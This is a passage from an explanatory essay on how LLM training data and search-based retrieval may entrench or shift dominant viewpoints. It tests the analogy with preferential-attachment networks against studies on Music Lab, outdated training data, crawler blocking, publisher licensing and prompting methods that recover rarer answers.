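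The most common answers at the start of these simulations did not always last. In one run of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video platform, xQc went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had mentioned often, disappeared. Nine runs of this question produced different sets of streamers in the final answers. In another simulation, the video game Half-Life appeared in every answer at first and in none by the end.

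Much of this looks like drift. Suppose a model names a streamer in half of its answers. If somebody publishes one of those answers and the model then copies it exactly, the streamer is equally likely to appear in every later answer or in none. Like drift in a corpus, this drift does not favour the larger side.

Drift is extremely slow in a training corpus with a million pages on a question, but a model that uses search may read only ten. By the approximation used earlier, a 70/30 split among ten pages lasts about 12 rounds if each round replaces all ten. If people publish new pages and search engines index them every few days, one side can disappear from the model's answers within weeks.

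Real search results should change more slowly than simulated ones, because people keep publishing their own pages. Graphite left this out of its simulations, as did Wang and colleagues. The model's own articles also compete with many other pages, so a search engine may never show them to the model.

The effects of retrieval are easier to reverse than those of training because retrieval does not change the model. If a search engine drops a page, the next answer no longer draws on it, although the page can still influence later models if a crawler has already copied it into a training corpus.

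## Where does the comparison with networks break down?

In the network models of Barabási and Albert and of Karimi and colleagues, a node never loses a link. The comparison fails here because a search engine can drop a page overnight, and a developer can leave a website out of the next corpus. How far it fails elsewhere depends on whether the other parts of the models have counterparts in training, and on whether text behaves as the models predict. They predict that chance helps determine which nodes gain the most links, that early nodes keep a lead, and that these gains are permanent.

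### The terms of the model

| Network model | Closest counterpart in training | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A page, a source or a viewpoint | Loosely, since one page can express several viewpoints |
| Link | A citation, or a page that repeats another | Well for citations, poorly for repetition, which often has no traceable origin |
| Degree | The number of copies or mentions in the corpus | Well for the corpus, but a trained model keeps no such count |
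| Arriving node | A newly published page | Fairly well |
| Choice of target | None in pretraining | Writers, filters and search tools make choices, but a training document does not |

The last row matters most. If common viewpoints attract new pages the way well-connected nodes attract new links, that attraction must come from the people and models that write the pages or the software that selects them.

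A subtler problem is that the model learns a claim's share of mentions but not the total number of mentions. Pretraining rewards a model for matching proportions, so a claim with 700 mentions out of 1,000 ends up with the same probability as one with 70,000 out of 100,000, as long as both are common enough to learn.

The growth model also uses a share to choose the next target, so this loss doesn't invalidate the comparison. But the total determines how easily a share can change. A hundred new pages can overturn a majority among 50 old ones but barely change the shares among 50,000. Accumulated links keep shares stable in a network, while a training corpus does this only as long as the developer keeps the old text.

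### Arbitrary winners

If early luck decides who leads, separate runs from the same starting point should produce different winners. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with people. Its website, Music Lab, let visitors play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

The software randomly put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds", where people also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

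The first experiment had 7,149 participants, about 700 in each world, and showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second had 7,192 new participants and listed the songs in a single column. In its eight worlds, the most downloaded songs came first, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of the downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so small samples alone can't explain the differences. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, but the change of layout may have contributed, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list.

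A song's quality limited how much chance could affect its success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality also stayed fairly stable as more people arrived, so visible download counts gave some songs a larger lead but didn't make it keep growing.

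A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, showed some of its 12,207 participants false figures that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the popularity ranking across the whole market did not end up reversed.

Separately built language models often agree, as *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also notes, but this is weak evidence for or against the prediction that winners are arbitrary. Unlike the eight worlds, which were separate, models learn from overlapping crawls of a single web. If luck had put one viewpoint ahead on that web, every model would have inherited the same winner. Agreement could also come from preferences the models share, for example because their developers use similar filters and raters, even if no lead had accumulated.

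Graphite's simulations of repeated retrieval are a closer parallel to Music Lab. Nine runs of the same question about streamers ended with different sets of names, much as Music Lab's eight worlds ended with different rankings. Researchers could run a similar test for training by starting several chains of models from one corpus, keeping them separate and checking whether the same viewpoint becomes dominant in each.

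### Do older sources keep their lead?

In the growth model, older nodes have more links on average. If training data followed a similar pattern, old sources, or old versions of a page, would have more weight than new ones.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found this pattern in several early open models. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023.

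The old versions came mostly from Common Crawl. Each new crawl contains a lot of old text, and deduplication missed many copies that differed only slightly, for example in their citation numbers. The corpus therefore had more copies of an old version than of the current one.

Developers can cancel such a lead by including extra copies of another version. The Pile, an open corpus, included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it predicted that version best. Models trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, best predicted an earlier version. Three copies may have been enough only because the Pile contained relatively little text from Common Crawl.

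Later work suggests that models are less out of date in other respects. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tenses a model associates with different years to estimate which year it treats as the present. Across 13 models, this estimate differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the method of Cheng and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a model may use tenses that fit the current year and still have learned an article mainly from an old version.

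Changes of office-holder are a more direct test of whether models give an old claim more weight than a new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another, for example as head of state, chief executive or head coach. They asked four pretrained models who holds the office. The models gave the earlier holder's name the higher probability in only 53% to 54% of cases.

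In some of those cases, the model hardly knew the newer name, so Hossain and colleagues excluded cases in which a model gave that name a very low probability even when the question included a suitable date. In the remaining cases, a model knew the newer name but preferred the older one between 4% and 10% of the time. The rate was highest for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the older names had appeared more often in training, but did not count mentions.

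In one test, language models usually chose the newer medical guideline when it disagreed with an older one. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on which an old and a new guideline disagree. GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. All 14 models in the comparison chose the newer one more often, including small models such as Llama 3.1 8B (55% versus 25%).

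The year alone can't explain why the models did better with the newer guideline. The questions named that guideline's year, which may have helped, but when Guan and colleagues asked for the older guideline by its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the newer one.

Even so, the models knew the most recent guidelines less well than older ones. Their accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the end of the training data. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines have had more time to gather citations. A new guideline can thus displace the one it replaces and still be less familiar to the models than older guidelines on other subjects.

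Political news can also spread quickly. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) notes that changes such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister soon entered the training data of newer models. As a result, datasets built to test whether models can learn such updates became less useful within a few years.

Age therefore seems to matter less than how many old copies survive and whether people still repeat them. Copies of an old Wikipedia article can stay online for years, while doctors have good reason to stop recommending a withdrawn treatment. None of these studies tested whether old versions gain new copies faster, which preferential attachment would require. An old version can have more copies just because it has had longer to accumulate them.

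### Sources that leave the corpus

A leading source can also lose its place, sometimes by its owner's choice. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 of the most popular websites on 25 November 2026 and could read this file on 6,368 of them. Of those, 17.8% asked Common Crawl's crawler to stay away, 16.8% asked the one OpenAI uses to collect training data, and 6.7% asked the one OpenAI uses for search.

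Leading news sites are much more restrictive. According to Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*, 79% of 100 top American and British news sites bar at least one training crawler, and 71% bar at least one that fetches pages for live answers. These percentages count sites that bar at least one crawler of each type, while AnswerIndex's figures are for single crawlers, so the percentages would be higher even if both groups of sites had the same policies.

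Restrictions on AI crawlers also change which kinds of source remain open to them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share had risen from 23% in September 2023 for reputable sites but stayed flat for misinformation sites, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Suppose a corpus has 90 pages about some event from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites. If 60% of the first group and 9% of the second disappeared, 36 and about 9 would remain, and misinformation would double its share from 10% to 20%. The real effect on any one corpus is probably smaller, because a site that bars one company's crawler may admit another's. But this is the opposite of cumulative advantage, because the sources that were ahead lose share, partly because their owners think the content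 is valuable enough to sell.

A request in robots.txt also doesn't guarantee that a source disappears from training data, because crawlers can ignore it (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised to support a common signal for opting out of training (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). Compliance with that signal is also voluntary, and the four companies have given different timetables (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

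Old crawls are a further obstacle, because a publisher that opts out today withholds its new articles while its old ones stay available unless Common Crawl removes them from its archive. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Although Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, 353,000 of the robots.txt files that the study examined mentioned its crawler, probably because many owners added the rule after Common Crawl had saved their pages. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl took New York Times articles out of recent crawls.

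Restrictions on crawling could give older text the lasting advantage that the growth model predicts, though for a different reason. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) warned that these restrictions would tilt training data towards older content and away from news and forums. It found that in less than a year, robots.txt files had come to restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and that websites' terms of service restricted nearly 45%.

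Licensing can bring a blocked source back into training data, but only for the companies that pay. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, now bars all crawlers by default and admits about 60 chosen ones. Three of these belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Deck reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar crawlers by default. In November 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year licensing agreement. If each developer signs with different publishers, their corpora should become less alike.

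*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports, however, that training is becoming a smaller part of these agreements. Some newer agreements pay for the use of content in answers. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme that pays publishers according to how much an AI product uses their content and whether it credits them. This is closer to preferential attachment than anything in pretraining, because a source that models already use heavily earns more. The loop would be complete only if publishers spent that money on work that brought them still more citations, and nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

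Developers also change the data mixture themselves, sometimes partway through training, so a source's weight can change while a single model is being trained. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that the year implied by two OLMo 2 models shifted when the developers switched to different data for a later stage of pretraining. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found signs of several partial cut-off dates in some models, possibly one for each training stage.

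### Missing views or missing answers

A viewpoint can remain in the corpus, and even in the model, without appearing in ordinary answers. *PRISM* (2026) points out that the cause can lie in the model's weights, so changing how the software samples tokens may not restore the missing viewpoint.

Changing the question often helps. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The user or a program then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities.

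Asking for a long list can work about as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gave models simple questions with many correct answers. A single answer covered 6% of the possibilities, which is little evidence about the model, since one answer can't cover more than one of them. Llama 8B covered 48% of the possibilities when it listed up to ten answers and 92% when it listed up to 100. GPT-4o reached 93%. The models could still produce most of the answers that a user would rarely see.

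A model that can list a rare answer may still give it less often than people do. The model's probabilities are more informative about this, and in the test with US states they came close to the proportions in the corpus. But naming a state is easier than presenting an unpopular opinion well, and these experiments did not include disputed political questions.

In their study of office-holders, Hossain and colleagues examined cases in which a model had learned the newer name but favored the older one. When they put a date in front of the question, the model gave the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. They had selected the cases partly by how the models responded to a dated question, so a high figure is not surprising.

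They also edited the models' internal activity without changing the question. For each type of office, they calculated the average change that a date produces in that activity, then added it while the model processed an undated question. This brought back the newer name in 29% to 62% of cases, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. In many of these cases, the model therefore contained the newer fact but didn't give it by default.

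The default answer still matters more for the training loop, because people mostly publish what a model writes when they ask an ordinary question. Suppose human writing is split 70/30 between two views, models write 35% of each corpus, and they give the majority view almost every time. The majority's share of the corpus rises to about 80%, even if every model could describe the minority view on request. If people instead asked models for the probability of each view and published answers in those proportions, the share would stay at 70%.

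Prompting also can't recover content the model never learned, such as a fact below the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues measured. A later model can learn that content only if the original documents survive.

### Inequality without preferential attachment

These failures count against the network model as a literal description of training, but its defenders can reasonably reply that real networks don't follow the model exactly either. Web pages disappear along with their links, yet the web is still very unequal, so inequality can last for years without exact preferential attachment.

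One cause is a difference in attractiveness. Karimi and colleagues mention an extension by Bianconi and Barabási in which each node has a constant "fitness" $\eta_i$, and attracts a new link with probability

$$\Pi_i=\frac{\eta_i\,k_i}{\sum_l \eta_l\,k_l}$$

A young node with high fitness can overtake an older one. For a web page, fitness might be its usefulness or a style that quality filters favour. Fitness corresponds to the constant advantage *c* in the earlier equation for the odds. Downloads in Music Lab were unequal even in the independent group, where nobody saw what others had chosen, so differences in appeal can produce some inequality without any feedback.

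Old text can also preserve a lead that nothing reinforces. Suppose 70 of the 100 pages on a question support one side, and every new page is equally likely to support either side. If the old pages stay in the corpus, that side still has 60% of the pages when the corpus has doubled and 52% when it has grown tenfold. The corpus as a whole would therefore show a majority for that side long after new writers had stopped favouring it.

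Researchers would see the difference if they looked at new pages separately. In this example the new pages are split 50/50, while proportional copying would split them 70/30. Even a 70/30 split among new pages would not prove copying, because 70% of the writers might have reached the same view by themselves. To test for copying, researchers would need a group like Music Lab's independent one, whose members write about the question without first seeing what others, or a model, have written.
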